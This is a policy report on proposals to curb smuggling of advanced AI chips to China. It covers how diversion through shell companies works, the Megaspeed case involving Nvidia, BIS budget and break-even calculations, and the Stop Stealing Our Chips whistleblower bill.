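# Proposals to strengthen enforcement against AI chip smuggling

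## How do banned AI chips get to China, and who is supposed to stop them?

AI chip smuggling is the covert shipment of advanced American-designed AI chips to buyers in China whom US law bars from having them. AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built to train and run AI models. Nvidia, a California company, designs most of the chips involved, and server makers build them into machines that usually hold eight or more. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US government license to send the most powerful AI chips to China. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled there in 2024, though they thought anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand possible.

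Few of the banned AI chips that reach China leave the United States illegally. Most of the reported cases begin with a sale that looks lawful, to a company in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore, and become smuggling when someone sends the chips on to China. Export officials call this diversion, which means moving a lawfully exported item to a buyer or country barred from having it. Proposals to stop it include bigger enforcement budgets, rewards for informants, heavier penalties, stricter checks on buyers and chips that report their own location. Several made progress in Congress in late 2026, after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with a customer in Singapore. How much each could achieve depends on who does the checks now and how smugglers have got past them.

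### Controlled chips, and who screens the buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its AI chip rules are based mainly on performance. In the October 2023 version, BIS scored a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and controlled chips that scored 4,800 or more. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, scores 4,992, and its successor, the H100, scores nearly 16,000. BIS also added a test of performance per unit of chip area, to cover smaller chips that a buyer could combine to match the performance of a controlled one.

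McGuire explains in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the October 2023 revision also blocked sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever it took delivery. A Chinese firm could no longer simply buy H100s for a data center in Malaysia. Whether a buyer counted as Chinese now depended on its ownership and control as well as the address on the order.

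Grunewald and Fist say the controls are meant to target military and intelligence projects backed by the Chinese state. The usual argument for controlling sales to the whole country, and not just to its armed forces, is that a chip used by a shopping site can be used by a weapons laboratory a month later.

BIS decides on license applications, sends officials abroad to check that goods are where the buyer said they would be, and can impose civil fines, while the Justice Department prosecutes crimes. BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign organizations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a license. The standard for listing an organization is well short of proof. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), it requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organization has acted against US security or foreign policy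 interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide together. According to the Federal Register, they can add a name by majority vote but need unanimity to remove one.

BIS has few people to carry out checks abroad. In mid-2025, Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers, the BIS officials posted overseas for this work, for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. As of May 2024, the agency reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on its own staff. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments also reportedly limit its investigations inside China. BIS therefore has little chance of finding a server once it has crossed the Chinese border, so an effective check has to happen before then.

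The earlier checks have fallen largely to the companies that sell the chips. Until November 16, 2026, an exporter needed no license to sell H100s to a company in Malaysia or Singapore, provided the company was not Chinese. No official had to review such a sale before the goods left, so the seller judged whether the buyer was what it claimed to be. BIS began requiring a license on that date, under rules that McGuire says cover Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

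The law gives sellers limited reason to check carefully where their chips go. Under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the 2018 law that gives BIS its powers, a company faces criminal penalties only if it breaks the rules willfully. BIS can fine a company that did not know about a diversion, but it reportedly hesitates to do so. Grunewald and Fist conclude that companies have an incentive to check only as much as they must to avoid legal trouble, and that US chip firms often do not know where their products end up. In December 2024, staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations proposed that BIS charge a company with a "knowing" violation if it failed to look into clear warning signs and a violation followed.

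### A $120 million order through Malaysia

One reported order shows how a chip gets from a lawful sale to a Chinese data center. The order was for servers containing 2,400 H100s and was worth $120 million, or $50,000 per chip including the server. At the usual eight chips per server, that is 300 servers. The details deserve some caution because they come from press reports rather than court findings, but the methods match what other sellers have told journalists.

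The buyer was in China and could not order the chips openly, so it went to a broker in Malaysia and bought them through a shell company there. A shell company has little or no real business and, in this case, exists to hide who is buying. To the supplier, this looked like a Malaysian firm equipping a Malaysian data center, a kind of sale that needed no license.

This was the easiest point at which to stop the order. The supplier could have asked why a company with no history needed 300 highly sought-after servers, where its money came from and who its customers were. It could also have asked to see a contract for electricity. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 300 of them need roughly three megawatts before cooling, and a genuine operator can produce a contract for that much power. A supplier needs no special authority to ask these questions, but it has to be willing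 to risk losing a $120 million sale over the answers.

The smugglers next had to get past inspection, so they rented a data center to show the inspectors. The servers then went to China.

An inspection of this kind establishes only where the goods are on the day of the visit. To catch the Malaysian scheme, inspectors would have had to record serial numbers and come back unannounced, or confirm remotely that the machines were still running in the same building. With six officers for half of Asia, BIS could not make many such return visits. BIS does punish buyers who obstruct its visits. When it added a group of companies to the Entity List in 2024, Matthew Axelrod, then its head of enforcement, said in the announcement that foreign parties who stall or evade end-use checks would face consequences. That threat carries less weight with shell companies than with companies that have a business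 to lose, because the people behind a shell company can register another one.

The last chance to stop a shipment came at the port, where it depended on another country's customs service. According to Grunewald and Fist, most of the Chinese chip sellers whom journalists interviewed confirmed that they buy from several distributors, use shell companies abroad and disguise shipments in simple ways, such as labeling servers as tea or toys. When orders are spread over several distributors, none has to be large enough to raise questions at a distributor that checks only its own records. Officials could connect the orders if they had the data, but in 2024 nobody was required to tell BIS when a controlled chip changed hands abroad, which is why Grunewald and Fist proposed a notification rule.

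Another smuggler reportedly arranged an order worth $103 million, and authorities in Singapore arrested three people on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million.

### Megaspeed

The case that brought the subject before Congress involves much more money. Unlike a shell company, the buyer, a Singapore cloud-computing company called Megaspeed International, had data centers, a customer and Nvidia's endorsement. The dispute is over who was behind it and where all its chips went.

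AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the company to 2015, when it registered as 7Road International. It became Megaspeed in March 2023. Alice Huang, later its chief executive, controlled it. In October 2023, BIS blocked sales to companies headquartered in China. Three weeks later, according to New York Times reporting that McGuire draws on, ownership of Megaspeed passed from Huang's holding company to a newly formed company in Singapore. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner.

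Companies reorganize for many reasons, so the timing alone proves nothing, but a compliance officer's job includes noticing such coincidences. Megaspeed's accounts would have made the timing look stranger. McGuire notes that the company had no customers at the time and no experience running data centers. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets. At the price per chip in the Malaysian order, its cash would have bought about 114 H100s.

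Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, then became Megaspeed's main customer. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, and took some of their assets as security. The same person said that data center firms and their customers often make such arrangements. By the end of 2024, Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit, or roughly $2.2 billion. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, and its suppliers shipped them without a license because the buyer was, on paper, Singaporean.

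Until BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, a large gap in the rules let Chinese companies rent computing power from chips in other countries, including chips they could not legally buy. Renting to Alibaba was therefore not an offense in itself. The arrangement would have broken the rules if Megaspeed was actually a Chinese company, because its suppliers would then have needed licenses, or if some of the chips were moved from Southeast Asia to China.

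According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore had begun its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations in the purchase of servers.

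Nvidia's list did not stop Megaspeed from receiving AI chips, which McGuire reports went on coming from other Nvidia customers. One possible source was Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that is itself on the Entity List. Aivres had been a main supplier to Megaspeed, and it could buy Nvidia chips without a license because the rules did not prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States, which are not exports.

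The missing check here was an Entity List designation, which binds every exporter, whereas a company's own "no sell" list covers only the sales it makes itself. Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the list on November 23, 2026. That was 17 months after the inspection in Singapore. The department also listed Apex, Megaspeed's subsidiaries in Thailand and Malaysia, and Swiftdata, which had taken over the ownership in 2023. There can be good reasons to wait, since a public listing alerts a suspect who is still under investigation. But for those 17 months, a supplier that had not heard of Nvidia's decision had no official notice to stop selling.

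Accounts differ on why it took so long. One explanation is that Commerce paused its inquiry after a request from the Justice Department (EconoTimes, *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request*, 2026). A Taiwanese news article, *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026), cites American newspapers as reporting that the inquiry stalled after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025. The two departments present the handover as the normal next step after an inspection, but they do not say in their statement what Commerce did on the case between the handover and the listing.

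Much of the rest is still only alleged. As of late November 2026, no authority had found that Megaspeed broke export rules, and EconoTimes reported no charges against either Megaspeed or Nvidia as of November 11. The Commerce Department justified the listings by a "significant risk" of diversion, which is the lower of the two standards available to it and not a finding that diversion took place. Alibaba called the listing of Apex erroneous and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and Megaspeed described its own business as lawful. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. An honest count, matched against suppliers' sales records, would do more than anything now public to establish whether chips were physically diverted, but it would not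 show who controlled the company.

Cooperation between the United States and Singapore has also been uneven. Officers from both countries inspected Megaspeed together, but Singapore said in November 2026 that it had received only "limited" US help in its own investigation of AI chip deals, despite repeated requests to the FBI and the Justice Department.

### The December 2026 hearings

Smugglers typically buy banned AI chips through shell companies or resellers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, then ship them to China, sometimes under false labels. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the export controls, and the Justice Department prosecutes criminal violations. "Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority", a 2025 paper from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand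 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It argues that BIS has too few staff and too little funding to stop the trade.

Huang told the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). According to McGuire, Huang said he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025. The Commerce Department was already investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and press reports of small-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips go back to 2023.

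Huang was more guarded about Nvidia's own responsibility. In his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any buyer it thought was passing them on to China or would do so. He also said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. This may well be true, and it follows the line ECRA draws for criminal cases, which depend on a company's state of mind, but it leaves open whether Nvidia should have known. In the hearing, he added that Nvidia could not answer for the companies to which its customers resold.

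Senators mainly wanted to know how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. They asked repeatedly but did not get a number, and McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who favors strict controls, called the answers evasive. Until investigators know how many chips went to which data centers, nobody can say whether Megaspeed was mainly a smuggling operation, mainly a lawful rental business that Washington later came to regret, or a mixture of the two. The distinction matters for policy as well as for blame, since smuggling and lawful rentals call for different remedies. For example, location reports from chips would expose physical smuggling but would not stop a tenant in Hangzhou from using servers that never leave Malaysia.

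McGuire concluded that the affair pointed to a "massive compliance failure" at Nvidia and showed the danger of leaving enforcement to private companies. Huang partly agreed on the second point, writing that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government had to work together. He listed Nvidia's changes: a chief compliance officer, a vice president for global intelligence, a board committee on export controls, and software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips. Most of these are too new to judge.

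*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces Scott's opening remarks, in which he asked whether companies could handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also asked why the government had allowed the sales. The committee is now seeking an answer from the Commerce Department, and has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

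The administration points to its prosecutions. According to the joint statement on Megaspeed, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. These are charges, not convictions, but they show that prosecutors can build cases when investigators have the names, shipments and records.

### The three measures in the defense bill

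The scandal also advanced legislation that had been waiting since the summer. The legislation is attached to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense bill, to which Congress often adds other measures because it almost always passes. The House approved its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a separate version, and *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026) was still comparing the two in mid-October. Leaders of both chambers then had to negotiate a common text.

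*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that supporters had been trying since July to get three export control measures into the package, and that Beijing protested the effort. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment.

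On December 3, shortly before the Huang hearing, Scott approved adding all three. This was the first time he had signaled support for them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on Bloomberg, reports that his was the last approval the plan needed, that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and that they expected to release the text within days.

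As of December 5, the measures had the backing of the relevant leaders but were not law. The compromise text still had to appear, pass both chambers and get the president's signature. McGuire thought all three measures were likely to pass by the end of the year. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, was more cautious, telling Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that there was as much as a 65 percent chance of at least a couple of them passing. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected President Trump to sign whatever the defense bill contained, because he wants the military spending in it. One reason for caution is that in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, taken out of that year's defense bill.

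Only the Chip Security Act, of the three, deals directly with finding chips that have already been diverted. A ban on Blackwell sales would not have affected the Malaysian order, because the law already barred its buyer from having H100s.

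## Would a bigger enforcement budget pay for itself?

BIS will have to enforce whatever Congress puts in the defense bill, but a separate spending bill funds that work. The Trump administration has asked Congress to nearly double the agency's budget for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Fines exceeded the cost of enforcement in fiscal 2025, but they covered only about 13 percent of it in fiscal 2024, and the biggest recent fines came from established companies, not chip smugglers. A better reason to spend the money is that it might keep chips out of China, whether or not it brings in fines.

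### The budget and the request

| Fiscal year | BIS total | Enforcement unit | Enforcement posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $191 million | $86 million | 247 |
| 2025 | $191 million | $87 million | 247 |
| 2026 | $235 million | $122 million | 299 |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | $301 million | 669 |
| 2027, Senate draft | $414 million | no separate sum | no separate number |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists $86 million for enforcement in 2024. The figure most often cited, about $55 million in Grunewald and Fist, covers only the part of the enforcement unit's money that counts as defense spending.

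Sources also disagree about staffing. BIS asked for a total of 1,077 positions in 2027, of which about 630 already exist and 448 would be new. Easterling (2026), in *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase For FY 2027*, took all 1,077 to be new. Kessler (2026), the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the enforcement unit would grow by 370 posts. Kessler also asked for 38 engineers and other technical experts. The other 40 new posts would go to investigations that are unrelated to smuggling and can lead to tariffs.

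Congress is unlikely to grant the whole request. For 2026 the administration asked for $303 million and Congress provided $235 million (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). That gave the administration about two-fifths of the increase it wanted. For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), would give BIS $414.2 million, or 92 percent of the request. The draft is dated November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year, when Congress had not yet settled on a final figure.

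### What the money would buy

Most of the increase would pay for investigators. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), a trade law firm, lists 290 more enforcement agents, 57 people to generate leads and help prosecute cases, and 40 more export control officers abroad. Roll Call reports another 23 support specialists. The 40 officers abroad are probably among the 290 agents, because counting them separately would exceed Kessler's total of 370.

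BIS argues that its agents have too many cases to pursue them properly. In its 2026 budget request, it reported an average of 23 cases per field agent, compared with 6 to 10 for agents at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations who do similar work. BIS had about 150 criminal investigators and wanted 193 more, which would have cut the average to about ten if the number of cases had stayed the same. The number of cases would probably have risen, because each agent also had an average of 19 leads to follow up.

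The engineers are needed because prosecutors can't charge anyone with exporting a chip illegally until an expert establishes that the chip needed a license. The expert may later have to explain this in court. In 2025, BIS had 33 technical staff doing this work for its 150 investigators. If it hired hundreds of agents without more engineers, cases would pile up waiting for expert review.

Officers abroad could do more to counter deception like that in the Malaysian order, where the smugglers rented a data center to show inspectors. BIS had 12 such officers worldwide in mid-2025. One of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* (Dorsey, 2025), a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation. Kessler counted 25 enforcement officials overseas a year later and wants 65. Several officers in Southeast Asia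 could make surprise return visits to far more buyers than one can.

BIS also needs better computer systems. Dorsey writes that it relies on ones developed in 2006 and 2008. Newer systems could flag suspicious patterns, such as several small orders that lead to the same warehouse. Grunewald and Fist cite a recommendation from another think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, to spend $25 million on data, software and analysts. The increases Kessler described to the committee account for about $211 million of the $215 million BIS wants, and he did not list new systems among them, so most of the money for any replacement would have to come from the enforcement unit's share.

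More agents could also affect sellers. In Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025), a former BIS agent expected a larger agency to visit more semiconductor companies and bring more cases. Sellers have done most of the screening, so a visit that persuades a distributor to ask a new customer for its electricity contract might prevent a diversion at little cost.

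### The break-even calculation

Grunewald and Fist make the most specific case that a bigger budget would pay for itself. They assume an increase of $122 million for fiscal 2026 and a price of $30,000 for an H100. The law lets BIS fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, or $60,000 per chip. Maximum fines on 2,100 chips would bring in $126 million, slightly more than the increase. To break even on that number of chips, BIS would need to collect about $58,000 for each. Their median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and 2,100 is 1.5 percent of that total.

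BIS actually requested a $112 million increase that year, which slightly lowers the number of chips on which it would need to collect maximum fines to recover the money. The 2027 request would add $179 million to the enforcement unit's budget, which raises the number to about 3,000 H100s, or 2 percent of the 2024 estimate.

The price they used is also conservative, because buyers usually pay for whole servers. The Malaysian order cost $50,000 per chip with the server included. The maximum fine on that order of 2,400 chips would be $240 million, which is $61 million more than the 2027 budget increase.

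The weak point is the assumption that BIS would collect the maximum. The calculation can be written as:

chips needed = budget increase ÷ (2 × price per chip × share of the maximum fine collected)

Grunewald and Fist set the last term at 100 percent. BIS has achieved that at least once, in its February 2026 settlement with Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment. The company agreed to pay $252 million, which Peters (2026) called the statutory maximum in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*. But Grunewald and Fist also cite the $300 million penalty that BIS imposed on Seagate in 2023 for selling hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei. The drives were worth about $1.1 billion, so the fine was 27 percent of their value, or about 14 percent of a penalty set at twice their value. At that rate, BIS would collect around $8,200 per H100 and would need fines on roughly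 22,000 of them to cover the 2027 increase. That is about one in six of the chips smuggled in 2024, on the median estimate.

The fines also have to be ones that BIS would not have collected with its existing staff. The budget increase is a yearly expense, so one large fine would not cover it permanently.

### What BIS has collected so far

Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee that his unit "generates far more in fines, forfeiture, and restitution than it costs". In fiscal 2025 its budget was $87 million, and it brought in $192 million in penalties, $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. The total is about $3.20 for every dollar in its budget.

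In fiscal 2024, by contrast, BIS's enforcement unit cost $86 million and brought in about a third of that, even counting forfeitures and restitution. BIS imposed about $6.5 million in civil penalties and obtained nearly $5 million in criminal fines, nearly $3 million in forfeitures and more than $15 million in restitution.

Averages over a longer period smooth out these swings. *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, reports that Lutnick told Congress agents bring in 3 to 10 times their cost each year. BIS's average since 2012 is $3.3 million in penalties per agent per year. The $151.9 million request for agents and their support staff is about $485,000 per post, so at that average a new agent would bring in almost seven times the cost. But in fiscal 2024 the fines came to about $77,000 per agent. The long-run average includes $1.19 billion from a 2018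 case against the Chinese telecom company ZTE and $300 million from Seagate.

The record for 2026 depends just as heavily on one case. Sheppard Mullin reports that BIS imposed more than $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of the fiscal year. All but about $6 million of that came from Applied Materials. Such uneven income is a poor basis for predicting how much penalty revenue the 290th new agent would bring in.

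None of the three largest recent settlements involved smuggled AI chips. Applied Materials shipped chipmaking equipment, Cadence Design Systems exported chip design software, and the Bosch case involved microelectronics and automotive software. All three are established companies with assets to protect, and they would rather settle than lose access to American technology or suppliers. By contrast, the owners of a shell company can abandon it when a penalty notice arrives, and they may never enter the United States. Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that BIS can effectively punish violators with a presence in the United States but finds this harder abroad.

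BIS could fine the American supplier instead, but it has reportedly been reluctant to. Courts can also order defendants in criminal cases to forfeit their profits. That works for smugglers who operate in the United States or in a country that will arrest them, but it would recover little from a broker who has already moved the money to China.

Enforcement can pay for itself for the government as a whole without giving BIS more money to spend, because fines go to the Treasury. Congress still has to provide the full $179 million through its yearly spending bills, however much BIS collected the year before. The Senate draft would let BIS keep payments for materials and services it provides, but it has no such provision for penalties. A separate whistleblower bill would use penalties to finance a fund, mainly to reward informants and follow up their tips.

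Fine revenue is also a flawed measure of whether enforcement works. If inspectors stop a shipment before it leaves Malaysia, there may be no violation to fine. If smugglers give up because they expect to be caught, fine revenue falls. An agency that had to earn its budget back would do better to investigate a large American company with thorough records than 20 shell companies, even if the shell companies were moving more chips.

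### The security case

Much of BIS's enforcement work never appears as revenue, and its results look more useful when measured by the goods it stopped. In the year that it imposed only $11.5 million in fines, it detained more than 700 shipments worth over $313 million in total, completed more than 2,600 seizures and made over 1,440 checks on end users in 60 countries. These figures cover every kind of controlled good, not only AI chips, and some detained shipments may have been lawful.

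Supporters of the increase often argue that it would be good value for money. In a letter to the leaders of the congressional appropriations committees, the advocacy group ARI (2026) called the increase a "critical investment". Grunewald and Fist write that their $55 million enforcement figure is half the cost of one F-35 fighter jet. Dorsey points out that in fiscal 2023 BIS processed license applications for goods worth $220.5 billion, more than 1,000 times its budget. That last comparison is a poor measure of value for money, because BIS did not protect $220.5 billion by processing the applications. Many of the goods posed no threat, and most of the smuggling in the reported cases involved sales that needed no application.

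A more useful measure is the cost of keeping one chip out of China. If the extra $179 million stopped a tenth of the 140,000 chips in the 2024 estimate, the cost would be about $12,800 per chip, which is less than half the price of an H100 and cheap by the standards of defense spending. If it stopped only 1 percent, the cost would be about $128,000 per chip. That might still be acceptable if the chips would otherwise have gone to a weapons program, but it would be hard to justify if they would have gone to an online retailer.

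Choosing confidently between those figures requires knowing how many diversions an extra agent prevents. The payoff also depends on how much China gains from smuggled chips, which is very uncertain. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips supplied between 1 and 40 percent of the computing capacity that China acquired in 2024 for training AI, with a median of 10 percent. Stopping a tenth of the trade would set Chinese developers back substantially if the true share was 40 percent, but would make almost no difference if it was 1 percent.

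The calculation treats the whole increase as spending on AI chip enforcement, which is unfair to BIS, because its agents also pursue exports to Russia, Iran and other countries. Matt Borman, then a senior BIS official, once joked that the agency spent 100 percent of its time on Russia sanctions, another 100 percent on China and a third 100 percent on everything else. Some of the benefit would therefore come from other cases, but even if Congress approved the full increase, only part of it might go toward stopping chip smuggling.

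Smugglers can also afford to outspend the people looking for them. Grunewald and Fist estimate that three reported smuggling operations made about $140 million in combined profit, which they describe as more than double the annual enforcement budget. That profit is 1.6 times the full $86 million line and less than half the requested $301 million. Smugglers can easily pay for another shell company or a few weeks in a rented data center, but BIS does not have to match them dollar for dollar, so the comparison does not establish how much Congress should spend. Checks have to be difficult to fool as well as frequent, and more money alone does not ensure that.

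### How quickly could BIS grow?

Even if Congress approved the full request, BIS could not fill 370 new enforcement positions at once. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024. That increase of 182 over 11 years is about half of what the enforcement unit alone would now have to fill. GAO also found that BIS had not assessed its long-term workforce needs, including how many people it needs and with what skills. Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendation to do so.

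When BIS asked for 226 enforcement posts for fiscal 2026, it budgeted for the equivalent of 176 people working a full year because it expected many to start partway through. Congress then lengthened the delay by passing that year's funding late. President Trump signed it on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). The 2027 funding is also late.

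New agents then have to learn export rules that change often and how to trace companies across several countries. For cases involving China, they also need to find someone who can read the documents. BIS has historically depended on career officials who stayed for decades, according to *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026). If many of those officials leave while BIS is hiring, new agents will have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from, and part of the budget increase will go toward replacing lost expertise.

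The hiring can still help enforcement. Sheppard Mullin reported in June 2026 that agents hired that fiscal year were already working on cases, and the number of officials abroad roughly doubled between mid-2025 and mid-2026. But a major investigation can take years, so the government would bear the costs well before it collected most of the fines. The 2027 increase probably won't pay for itself in 2027.

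### Money or political will?

The administration says the main obstacle is money. Kessler told Congress that his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". But his figures suggest that priorities also matter a great deal. Total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and a bigger budget explains almost none of the increase, because the enforcement budget hardly changed. Kessler credits the Trump administration's tougher approach, but that may explain less than he suggests, since some of the cases had probably been in preparation for years.

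Senator Warren argues that the administration has chosen not to enforce some of its rules. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) describes her July 23 letter to Kessler, which demanded documents under an ECRA provision that requires Commerce to give such information to senior members of the relevant committees.

Warren's complaint concerned foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Huawei had used a shell company to order potentially millions of advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. In January 2025, BIS responded with a rule requiring foundries to presume that an advanced chip needs an export license unless they have carried out certain checks. This presumption relied on a worldwide license requirement in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration later said it would rescind and not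 enforce. Warren argued that this left foundries free to supply unvetted intermediaries again, and that Kessler had failed to confirm whether BIS was enforcing the license requirement.

Her letter is an accusation from a political opponent and does not prove that more chips got through. But if she is right about the rule, hiring agents would not have fixed the problem, because agents cannot enforce a license requirement that their own agency has set aside. The license requirements that BIS introduced in November 2026 give a larger staff more rules to enforce, but they also add to its workload.

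BIS found the suspect in the Megaspeed case with its existing staff, and the 17-month wait for a listing came afterwards. If Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request, more BIS agents would not have shortened that wait. More agents might have helped earlier, in 2023, by asking how a company with no customers planned to run a data center.

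## Would paying whistleblowers uncover more smuggling?

Even a much larger BIS would have to guess which data centers to visit. The people who pack the servers, rent out the buildings and book the freight may already know which orders are suspicious, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay them to tell BIS. An informant whose tip led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. Rewards that large would probably expose more violations at large companies, which can pay fines. They would do less to expose shell companies, because BIS can rarely collect much from them to share with an informant. The Senate passed the bill on May 20, 2026, but it is not one of the three export control measures that congressional leaders have agreed to add to the defense bill.

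### What the Senate passed

Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, any individual could be a whistleblower except federal employees doing their jobs and people on certain government blacklists, including the Entity List. Foreign citizens would qualify. So would employees of a blacklisted company if they were not listed personally, so Megaspeed's staff could come forward.

To be paid, an informant would have to give the Commerce Department information that it didn't already have and that came from the informant's own knowledge or analysis. Forwarding press reports about Megaspeed would not qualify, but a warehouse worker's record of the company's servers leaving for China might.

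Informants could report anonymously, including through a lawyer, but Commerce could require a name before paying. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if it was, to open a formal investigation. It would have to update the informant at least every 90 days. The size of an award would depend on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was, and people who reported together would split the award equally.

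Employers could not fire, demote, threaten or harass a whistleblower for reporting a violation. A whistleblower who was treated this way could sue in federal court for reinstatement, legal costs and twice the lost pay.

The money for awards would come from a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund in the Treasury. Fines would go into the fund only if the case began with an informant's tip or depended on one. The fund would also pay for investigating tips and running a secure website to receive them. Anything left at the end of the year, apart from money set aside for outstanding awards, would go to the government's general account.

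The bill introduced in 2025 allowed awards only when penalties exceeded $1 million, according to the *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that supports the program. The Senate dropped that minimum. Many export fines are small, so the change makes many more cases eligible.

Representative Tom Kean, the bill's House sponsor, offered a version that June as an amendment to the defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the $1 million threshold. It differs from the Senate text in several other ways.

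| | Senate text | Kean's version |
|---|---|---|
| Awards | Commerce may pay | Commerce must pay |
| Minimum fine | None | More than $1 million |
| Violations before the law takes effect | Not mentioned | Covered, if the report comes afterward |
| Updates to informants | Within 90 days, then at least every 90 days | Within 60 days, then at least every 180 days |
| Money kept in the fund at year's end | Enough for outstanding awards | $100 million, or more if pending awards require it |

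Whether the award is guaranteed could matter most to an informant. Someone deciding whether to risk their job would probably prefer a guaranteed 10 percent to a larger award that Commerce could refuse to pay.

The bill has met little open opposition. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, according to *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a page on the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. The Senate passed its version by unanimous consent, meaning no senator objected. The House received the Senate version the next day and had taken no further action by June, according to Congress Docket.

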